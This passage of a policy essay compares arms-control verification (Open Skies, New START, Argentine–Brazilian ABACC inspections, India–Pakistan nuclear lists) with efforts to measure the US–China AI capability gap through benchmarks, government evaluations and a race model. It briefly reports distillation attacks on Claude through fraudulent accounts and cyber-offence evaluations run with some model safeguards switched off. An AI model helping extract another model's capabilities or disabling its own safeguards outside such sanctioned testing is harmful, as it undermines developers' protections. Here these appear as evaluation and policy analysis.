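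The Treaty on Open Skies revived a proposal Eisenhower made in 1955. From 2002, it allowed more than thirty countries in Europe and North America to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, and every member could obtain the photographs. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of a non-member's border, and Russia applied this rule to the two regions because it had recognised them as independent states in 2008. Georgia and most other governments considered them part of Georgia, which was a member. Regardless of what the aircraft could photograph, letting them through would have weakened Russia's claim that the regions were independent.

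The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia followed in December 2021, after the remaining members declined to guarantee that they would not pass photographs to the United States. The aircraft and cameras had worked well. European countries without satellites of their own probably lost more than the United States, which had many.

Russia has a good case against the United States over the ABM Treaty, because the United States abandoned limits that Russia was observing. Its case is much weaker on the INF Treaty, and it restricted Open Skies flights before the United States withdrew from that treaty. None of these disputes explains why Russia attacked Ukraine.

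### New START without inspectors

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2010. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service (RTVE, *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"*, 2026).

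Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts uncovered its front end but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two governments also exchanged data every six months and sent a notice whenever a missile or bomber moved or changed status. By early 2023, they had sent more than 25,000 notices.

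New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that Russia and the United States each have about 1,700 deployed warheads. Partly because of the counting rule, these estimates do not show that either country exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550.

Russia and the United States halted New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022, Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to keep to its limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought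 its defeat in Ukraine. He also cited Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, which he said the West had assisted, and British and French nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover.

Coe and Vaynman's security requirement fits part of this explanation, since a country at war has good reason to keep people who might help its enemy away from its bomber bases. But this does not explain why Russia ruled out every inspection, including at missile bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, or why it stopped exchanging data. In June 2023, the United States proposed discussing nuclear limits separately from the war, and Russia later refused. Brezhnev had kept nuclear limits separate from the Vietnam War, but Putin chose to link them to the war in Ukraine. The suspension looks mainly like a decision to stop cooperating.

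In the 1970s, satellites could not count warheads. By 2023 the United States and Russia had a method for counting them. Verification broke down because Russia stopped allowing its use, not because the technology was inadequate.

The refusal caused a dispute over measurement. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notices, and each side had to rely more on its own monitoring. In January 2025, the State Department reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024. Such a small excess would hardly have affected the military balance, but the possibility gave American critics of the treaty another argument.

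In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not restore inspections or data exchange. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that carry one warhead each and could carry three. It can add 200 warheads without building another silo, and satellite photographs may show little change. Loading many missiles takes months or years, so the other side might notice the work, but it would struggle to determine the total.

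The United States did not accept the offer. Fox News reported that President Trump called New START a "bad deal" that Russia was violating, and that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, considered a treaty with only one nuclear power inappropriate. DiNanno pointed to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, and to China's build-up. RTVE cited figures of more than 600 warheads for China and about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. The United States now also disputed how many weapons each country should be allowed, because it no longer thought equality with Russia was enough when China had no limit.

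China has long said that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Perkovich, who is sceptical of American motives, argues that recent administrations urged China to join talks on terms that they knew it would reject but that helped them win money in Washington for new weapons.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two largest arsenals. The next day, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed a report that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for six months, and said any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). But on 11 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, and would base its conduct on a daily analysis of American military policy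 (TASS, *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies*). Russia could withdraw this promise at any time, and neither side had inspectors to check compliance.

Some cooperation continued between the United States and Russia. Their armed forces agreed in February to restore a high-level dialogue that had stopped in 2021. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) notes that both countries still carry out several Cold War risk-reduction measures, including notice of missile launches, and have centres that can exchange messages at any hour. These measures may have survived because they reveal much less than a warhead inspection and do not hold either side to a ratio. The same article suggests that the United States, Russia and China could all promise to stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but warns that the promise could become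 unstable without formal verification.

Russia and the United States have not started negotiating a replacement for New START. In July, Russia's ambassador in Geneva blamed Washington for the treaty's lapse, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In September, Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday," according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called this useful but "woefully insufficient" and pointed out that the three countries had been holding such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010.

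The day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. He also insisted that any dialogue about nuclear risks cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. On 5 December, Lavrov told the Doha Forum that reviving the earlier agreements would hardly be useful, Kommersant reported in *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026). If Russia keeps to that position, the two countries will need to agree on new limits before inspectors have anything to verify.

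## Nuclear checks between Argentina and Brazil and between India and Pakistan

Russia's quarrel with the West ended inspections that had been working. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, agreed to inspect each other, partly because they had together resisted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s. India and Pakistan also objected to the treaty and have fought several wars, yet every January since 1992 they have told each other where their nuclear facilities are.

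### A treaty with two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition. They must negotiate towards disarmament but have no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

The duty to accept inspection is just as uneven. The treaty places it on "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party", as quoted in the *Standard Text of an Agreement* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts those states' nuclear material to weapons, a system known as safeguards. The United States and Britain volunteered to open civilian plants as well, but the IAEA would have had to double its safeguards budget to inspect them all.

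Mehmood (2024) explains in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that India thought it unacceptable for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to let five countries keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely while everyone else renounced them. Pakistan welcomed the treaty's aim but also considered the treaty discriminatory and too weak in protecting countries without nuclear weapons. Argentina called the treaty the "disarmament of the disarmed," according to *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order*, and Brazil took the same position. These objections were about the treaty's terms, so better inspections could not have met them.

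### From visits to a joint agency

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America for centuries, and in the 1970s they quarrelled over hydroelectric dams on the Paraná river. Dunlap, in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, found that the two countries' nuclear officials made unexpected progress towards technical cooperation during the quarrel.

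Both countries were also in dispute with the United States over access to nuclear technology. In 1977 President Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from Brazil (Spektor 2015, *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*). Enrichment plants concentrate uranium for reactors and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel, but either can also produce material for bombs. Argentina was meanwhile arguing with the United States over whether it could buy a reactor and a heavy-water plant without opening its whole nuclear programme to inspection.

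In 1979 the two military governments settled the dispute over the river. In May 1980 a Brazilian president visited Argentina for the first time in more than four decades, and the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Before Argentina announced in 1983 that it had learned to enrich uranium, it told Brazil. Brazil likewise told Argentina about its own enrichment before announcing it in 1987.

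That July, President José Sarney of Brazil toured the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which had never been open to the public. President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited a secret Brazilian installation in April 1988, and Sarney visited another Argentine site that November. Such tours verify very little, because the hosts choose which rooms to show and the visiting president takes no samples. But they showed that two civilian presidents could open these plants over the objections of some of their own officers.

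In November 1990 Argentina and Brazil approved a common system of accounting for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The system works much like a stock audit. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, its books should show 520. If inspectors measure 518, they must explain the missing 2 kilograms. A shortfall of that size may just be measurement error, but one that is larger or recurs every year could mean that somebody is removing uranium.

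In July 1991, in Guadalajara, Mexico, Argentina and Brazil agreed not to test, make or acquire any nuclear explosive. For about ten years, Brazil had refused to renounce explosives for supposedly peaceful purposes such as excavation, but the agreement banned these too. The two countries also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run a common system in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* calls ABACC the only bilateral safeguards agency in the world.

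Other governments still had reason to doubt the arrangement, because two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's violations. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in December 1991. It is usually called the Quadripartite Agreement and took effect in March 1994. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) covers all nuclear material in both countries. The IAEA must take ABACC's work into account but also make its own measurements.

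The agreement also limits what the inspectors learn. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it may not pass what it finds to other governments. A country can insist that inspectors read sensitive plant designs on its premises instead of taking copies away. It can also reject individual inspectors, but the IAEA's board can take the matter up if repeated rejections impede inspections.

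### Equal duties and the Additional Protocol

Argentina and Brazil had the same obligations and inspection rights under these agreements. Neither had nuclear weapons, so a ban on them affected both equally. The 1991 agreements also confirmed their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination." ABACC thus gave the two countries most of what they said the NPT lacked. But the five nuclear-weapon states still kept their weapons and had no duty to admit ABACC's inspectors.

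Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, according to ABACC. Argentina hoped that membership would help it obtain foreign technology. Brazilian officials were more divided. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva criticised the decision to join in a speech to a military audience during his successful 2002 presidential campaign.

Brazil went on to object to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that the IAEA offers its members. Ordinary safeguards concentrate on material that a government has declared, so a secret plant with its own supply of uranium would not appear in the accounts. Iraq hid much of its programme this way before 1991. The Additional Protocol, drafted in response, gives the IAEA more information and access to more places so that it can look for undeclared work.

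Brazilian officials argued that the protocol was too intrusive and favoured countries that already had nuclear weapons. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil ruled out further non-proliferation commitments until those countries took effective steps to disarm. Spektor reports that Argentina and Brazil still rejected the protocol together in 2015, and that their joint refusal had drawn them closer. Some Argentines thought that signing it themselves would encourage Brazil to follow. Others feared that it would make ABACC redundant and cost Argentina its best source of information about the Brazilian programme.

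When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende in 2004, it admitted inspectors but would not let them see the centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium, because it feared industrial espionage. Inspectors could in principle still measure the uranium going in and coming out.

The Brazilian navy also wanted a nuclear-powered submarine, which the Quadripartite Agreement allows. While nuclear material is powering a submarine, special procedures replace the normal ones. The IAEA learns the quantity and composition of the material, but it has no right to approve the project or see classified details. The navy had argued against building a bomb, so its interest in submarines is weak evidence that it wanted a bomb. The exemption still limits what inspectors can follow, and more access elsewhere would help offset this.

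In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, gave Brazil less reason to sign the Additional Protocol. It agreed to treat the Quadripartite Agreement as a provisional substitute for the protocol when its members decide whether to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, nonetheless used ABACC's thirtieth anniversary to ask for safeguards that matched the growth of the two countries' nuclear programmes.

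### Whether trust came before inspection

At the same event, Grossi credited ABACC with helping to end a potentially disastrous arms race between Argentina and Brazil. This is hard to accept in full, because the two countries had settled their river dispute twelve years before ABACC existed, and by 1984 Argentine military academies no longer taught that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

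Spektor used declassified documents and a three-day group interview with people who had negotiated the cooperation. He found plenty of suspicion and accusations on both sides, but little sign that either government feared the other would soon build a bomb. Many of the scientists had trained together in Europe and the United States, and they seem never to have thought that their counterparts were seriously considering building one.

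Argentina's reaction to Brazil's secret nuclear test site supports his view. Brazil's armed forces ran an enrichment programme outside international safeguards and had a test facility at Cachimbo. The site became public in late 1986 and early 1987, but the Brazilian government denied its existence until 1990. Argentine officials already knew about the site and kept cooperating. They believed that the programme was small, split between rival armed services and unlikely to produce a weapon soon, and that Brazil's civilian leaders needed time to bring it under control. A much smaller deception would have ended the talks between the United States and Iraq.

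The people Spektor interviewed were recalling events from about thirty years earlier, and negotiators who succeeded may remember less fear than they felt. The Central Intelligence Agency saw strong incentives for both countries to build weapons. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge also describe each country as suspicious of the other's claim that its purposes were peaceful. Some scholars have explained the cooperation as insurance for Argentina, arguing that it wanted to bind a stronger Brazil before the gap grew because it had lost the Falklands War and its economy was shrinking.

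Both governments had other reasons to cooperate. They were short of money, and Argentina stopped building a reprocessing plant in 1990 after technical and financial difficulties. Alfonsín and Sarney had both taken over from military regimes and used nuclear diplomacy to assert control over their armed forces. Neither country was dissatisfied in Powell's sense, since neither stood to gain from a war with the other.

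Argentina and Brazil also had similar capabilities: both could enrich uranium by 1987, and neither had a weapon. An agreement therefore did not require either country to reveal that it was far behind, as the Soviet Union would have had to do in 1955, or to accept the other's permanent lead. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the equal terms more easily than they could reproduce the near-equal capabilities.

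ABACC may have mattered more after the two countries became friendly. In 2004 a Brazilian minister lost his job after saying his country should learn how to build nuclear devices. Vice President José Alencar later praised the value of a nuclear deterrent and stayed in office. Argentine officials worried enough to discuss with American diplomats in 2009 what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed a weapon. They said Argentina would respond by demonstrating advanced peaceful technology, perhaps a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Argentine inspectors were still visiting Brazilian plants, so their government did not have to judge Brazil by its politicians' speeches.

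Spektor thinks these arrangements have managed mutual suspicion without removing it. Even this smaller claim for ABACC is hard to prove. The two countries' officials and scientists had close ties by then, and budget cuts were limiting Brazil's nuclear plans from 2012 onwards, so a new rivalry might not have developed even without ABACC.

### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan are a harder case because they have never settled their dispute over Kashmir. After Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, Pakistan received reports that India might attack its uranium-enrichment plants. In 1983 Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme, warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai.

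In December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India and President Zia-ul-Haq of Pakistan publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Their officials spent three years turning this promise into a written agreement. According to Mehmood, the main obstacle was a clause Pakistan wanted on regular contacts to implement the agreement. India thought the clause unnecessary and suspected that Pakistan, which had long proposed mutual inspections, would use it to introduce them. The two governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988 without the clause or any provision for inspections.

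The agreement between India and Pakistan requires each government to give the other the coordinates of its nuclear installations every 1 January. The lists cover military as well as civilian facilities, including reactors and enrichment plants. The governments first exchanged them in 1992. They did so again in January 2002, after cutting transport links and sending tens of thousands of troops to the border, as Dawn's *Nuclear list exchange eases tension* (2002) reported.

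India and Pakistan fought again for four days in May 2025. On 1 January 2026 they exchanged lists of their nuclear assets for the 35th consecutive year (Husain, 2026, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*). The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) describes the agreement to exchange these lists as the only one between the two countries that they have always implemented.

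The exchange requires very little of either government. The Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) describes officials handing a list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad while their counterparts in New Delhi hand one to a Pakistani diplomat. Neither government has to go first, so the exchange avoids the problem that defeated the American and Soviet plans of 1946. A list also reveals much less than a visit. The other side probably already knows the location of any large reactor from satellite photographs, and it learns nothing from the list about what happens inside.

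India and Pakistan also do not have to take a position on Kashmir to list their reactors, because the lists can be complete and accurate whichever country should govern the territory. By contrast, Russia was defending its view of where Georgia's border ran when it restricted Open Skies flights near Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

The promise not to attack is nearly as easy to keep, because either country could expect an attack on its own nuclear sites if it struck the other's. Even without the agreement, both governments would normally prefer not to attack these sites. This helps explain why the agreement has lasted, but it also makes it hard to credit the agreement with preventing any attack.

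India and Pakistan's confidence-building measure has survived for decades without meeting Lodgaard's condition about territory, but it may not have built much confidence. Mehmood argues that it ended fears of attacks on nuclear sites. Yet in May 1998, as both countries were testing nuclear weapons, Pakistan warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva of massive retaliation if anyone attacked its installations.

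### What an unverified list leaves out

Nobody checks the lists of nuclear facilities that India and Pakistan exchange. The Stanley Center writes that each country gives the coordinates of "at least a set" of its facilities, which allows for the lists being incomplete. Suppose Pakistan has twelve facilities and lists ten, nine of which India already knew about. India learns the location of one more, but it cannot tell from the list that two others exist. It also learns nothing about how much bomb material any of the twelve produces or how many warheads Pakistan has. If satellite images later reveal one of the missing sites, India has grounds for suspicion but no right under the agreement to inspect it.

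A government that leaves a site off its list keeps the location secret, but it would have a weaker case that an attack there broke the agreement. So each government has some reason to list plants the other has probably already found, and less reason to list those it has not. The annual exchange is therefore better evidence that both governments still want the agreement than that either list is complete.

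Some critics call the lists symbolic, while others worry that they would help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Mehmood rejects the second criticism and thinks the agreement has lasted because it reassures both countries without weakening deterrence. For the same reason, he opposes proposals to extend the ban to cities and economic centres. A country that relies on the fear of nuclear retaliation would find it awkward to promise to spare the other's cities.

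He would instead add a separate ban on cyberattacks against nuclear facilities and a joint commission to settle questions about the agreement. The commission would be much like the regular contacts that Pakistan asked for in 1988, and India might well suspect, as it did then, that inspections would follow.

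## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI models

Nobody can record how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones as simply as India and Pakistan can list the locations of their reactors. Reactors don't move, and both governments know what one is. In October 2026, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap at 3 per cent, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave the same figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

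These figures are compatible because one is a difference in test scores and the other a difference in time. But readers who see only the score difference will think the race is nearly level, while those who see only the time difference may think it is nearly over.

### Counting in months

Most estimates start from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which anyone can score a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. By this index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

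In a related comparison published in May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

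For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Under the stricter rule, Kimi was about five months behind, because it had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro. Under the looser rule, it may have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, since the two scores' margins of error overlap widely.

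The gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. OpenAI has released some open-weight models, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. But people often use one gap as a stand-in for the other because the strongest open-weight models this spring were Chinese.

Epoch AI warned that its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. American companies also hold back some of their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and a badly hosted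 model can score below its real ability.

### An American examiner

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5 and was therefore about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier.

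CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with a level of ability and each task as a question with a level of difficulty, and assumes that the odds of success depend only on the difference between the two. A model with a 400-point advantage has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

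The two sides could both have been honest, because they disagreed about which tests should count. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on a public science benchmark. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent. On PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI wrote, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and Opus 4.6 led by 60 per cent to 44.

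An examiner has good reason to keep questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. But then DeepSeek can't check whether the questions were fair or the marking correct. This resembles the transparency–security trade-off, except that here the inspector has the secret. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them because they made DeepSeek look worst, but the set could still have happened to suit American models.

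A Chinese reader might also doubt CAISI's motives. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and when the first results appeared in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI's scientists may have worked independently of this message, and their eight-month estimate is close to the long-run average that Epoch AI reached without them. Still, Beijing would be unlikely to accept CAISI as the referee of an agreement.

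The pattern repeated with other models. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that the model was probably the best open-weight model for coding but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

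CAISI did not need anybody's permission, because it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran the model on its own servers. Open weights therefore allow unilateral monitoring in much more detail than a satellite photograph of a missile silo provides. Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models, which they can use only as far as the seller allows. So China, though behind, is revealing more than the United States, which is the reverse of the Soviet position in 1955. It does so for commercial reasons. Neither side can test models that the other has trained but not released.

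### Cyber tasks and the time to prepare

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a narrower gap, in the ability to attack computer systems. According to its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack without help, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also warned that its results support no conclusions about other capabilities and do not predict whether open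 models will repeat the jump that two American models made in April.

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the difference could still be large on hard tasks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Moonshot's new Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi never became able to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best American models did for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi scored 32.2 per cent overall and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

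The testers had switched off some of the safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This is the right comparison for judging what each country's developers have built. To judge what an ordinary criminal could use, testers would need to compare Kimi K3 with the public American versions, which refuse more, and they might find a smaller gap or none.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months and found Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 to be the best of the open models. People who defend computer networks therefore have roughly that long to fix the weaknesses that the best closed models can find, before anyone can download a model with similar skills and no effective safeguards.

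### One model, two scores

Even a single model can get different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, its maker published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The scores differed because of the harness, the software that gives a model the task, keeps track of earlier steps and carries out its moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

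If a Chinese model scored 60 per cent on the standard harness, it would be about 3 points behind GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 per cent, or about 40 points behind its score of 99.9 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the lower score to compare models, which is reasonable for judging a model by itself. But people use models with software built around them, and the higher score better indicates what OpenAI's customers can get. A fair comparison with that score would let the Chinese developer build a harness too.

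Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a special prompt that Z.ai supplied, and the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI scored the same model at 21.4 per cent on the Chrome benchmark in early July, and UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 24 per cent two weeks later.

The 3 per cent gap comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a gap of 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, so the gap on this benchmark is fairly clearly narrowing. The gap was 28 per cent in November on the index of another testing company, Artificial Analysis, where Ahmed gives scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one. Two good models will score close together on a benchmark of mostly easy questions, even if a hard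 one can show a large gap between them.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A treaty that set limits by test score would have to name the benchmark, the harness and the date, much as the naval treaties had to define a ton.

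### Distillation and who is entitled to what

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities," The Korea Times reported. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American developers' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling their models.

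The most detailed public evidence came from Anthropic in February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had traced the activity to them using network addresses, request details and information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check these claims because Anthropic has the records. The count also doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models and so affected the gap.

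Several Chinese developers dispute the accusation, according to Ahmed. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of it in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. The company said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used to train the underlying model might have included text generated by other AI systems. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, attributed the narrowing gap to DeepSeek's advances and to other Chinese developers that increasingly match them.

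The accusation of distillation adds a dispute about how much of the Chinese models' capability belongs to American companies to the dispute about how to measure it. Suppose both governments accepted that Chinese models were seven months behind. An American official could still say that they would be twelve months behind without distillation, and that the five months gained belonged to American companies. A Chinese official could reply that nobody took any weights, that the developers paid for the answers, and that American companies trained their own models on the work of writers who never agreed to it. Another benchmark would not resolve this. The two officials would also disagree about the rules, since American companies wrote the terms of service and China's government never accepted them.

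Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may affect measurements of the gap. The Decoder suggested that it might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on the Chrome flaws than its general ranking implied. A distilled model could pick up common skills more easily than rare ones, and so look closer to the frontier on everyday tests than on the hardest ones. This explanation is plausible, but less training on cyber tasks would produce the same pattern.

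### Whether agreeing on the gap would help

Agreement on the size of the gap might change less than one would expect, because the United States has not said how large a lead it wants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit answer seemed to be that a larger lead was always better. If she is right, the two countries would still disagree about how large each one's share should be, even if they trusted the same measurement of the gap.

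Better information could also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system will cause no disaster if it wins. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

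Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2, and e is 0.8. If both capabilities are public, the leader's care equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's care is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The other team could then overtake only by cutting its own care to 0.05. Overtaking would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.25). If the leader took any more care, the other team would prefer to overtake. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader takes full care and there is no danger.

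Averaging over all the leads that could occur gives these probabilities of disaster:

| How much a team minds losing (e) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. No real developer knows that little, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. When teams care a great deal about losing, learning the rival's capability raises the risk, because teams that discover they are nearly level drop most of their precautions. When they care only a little, learning it lowers the risk slightly.

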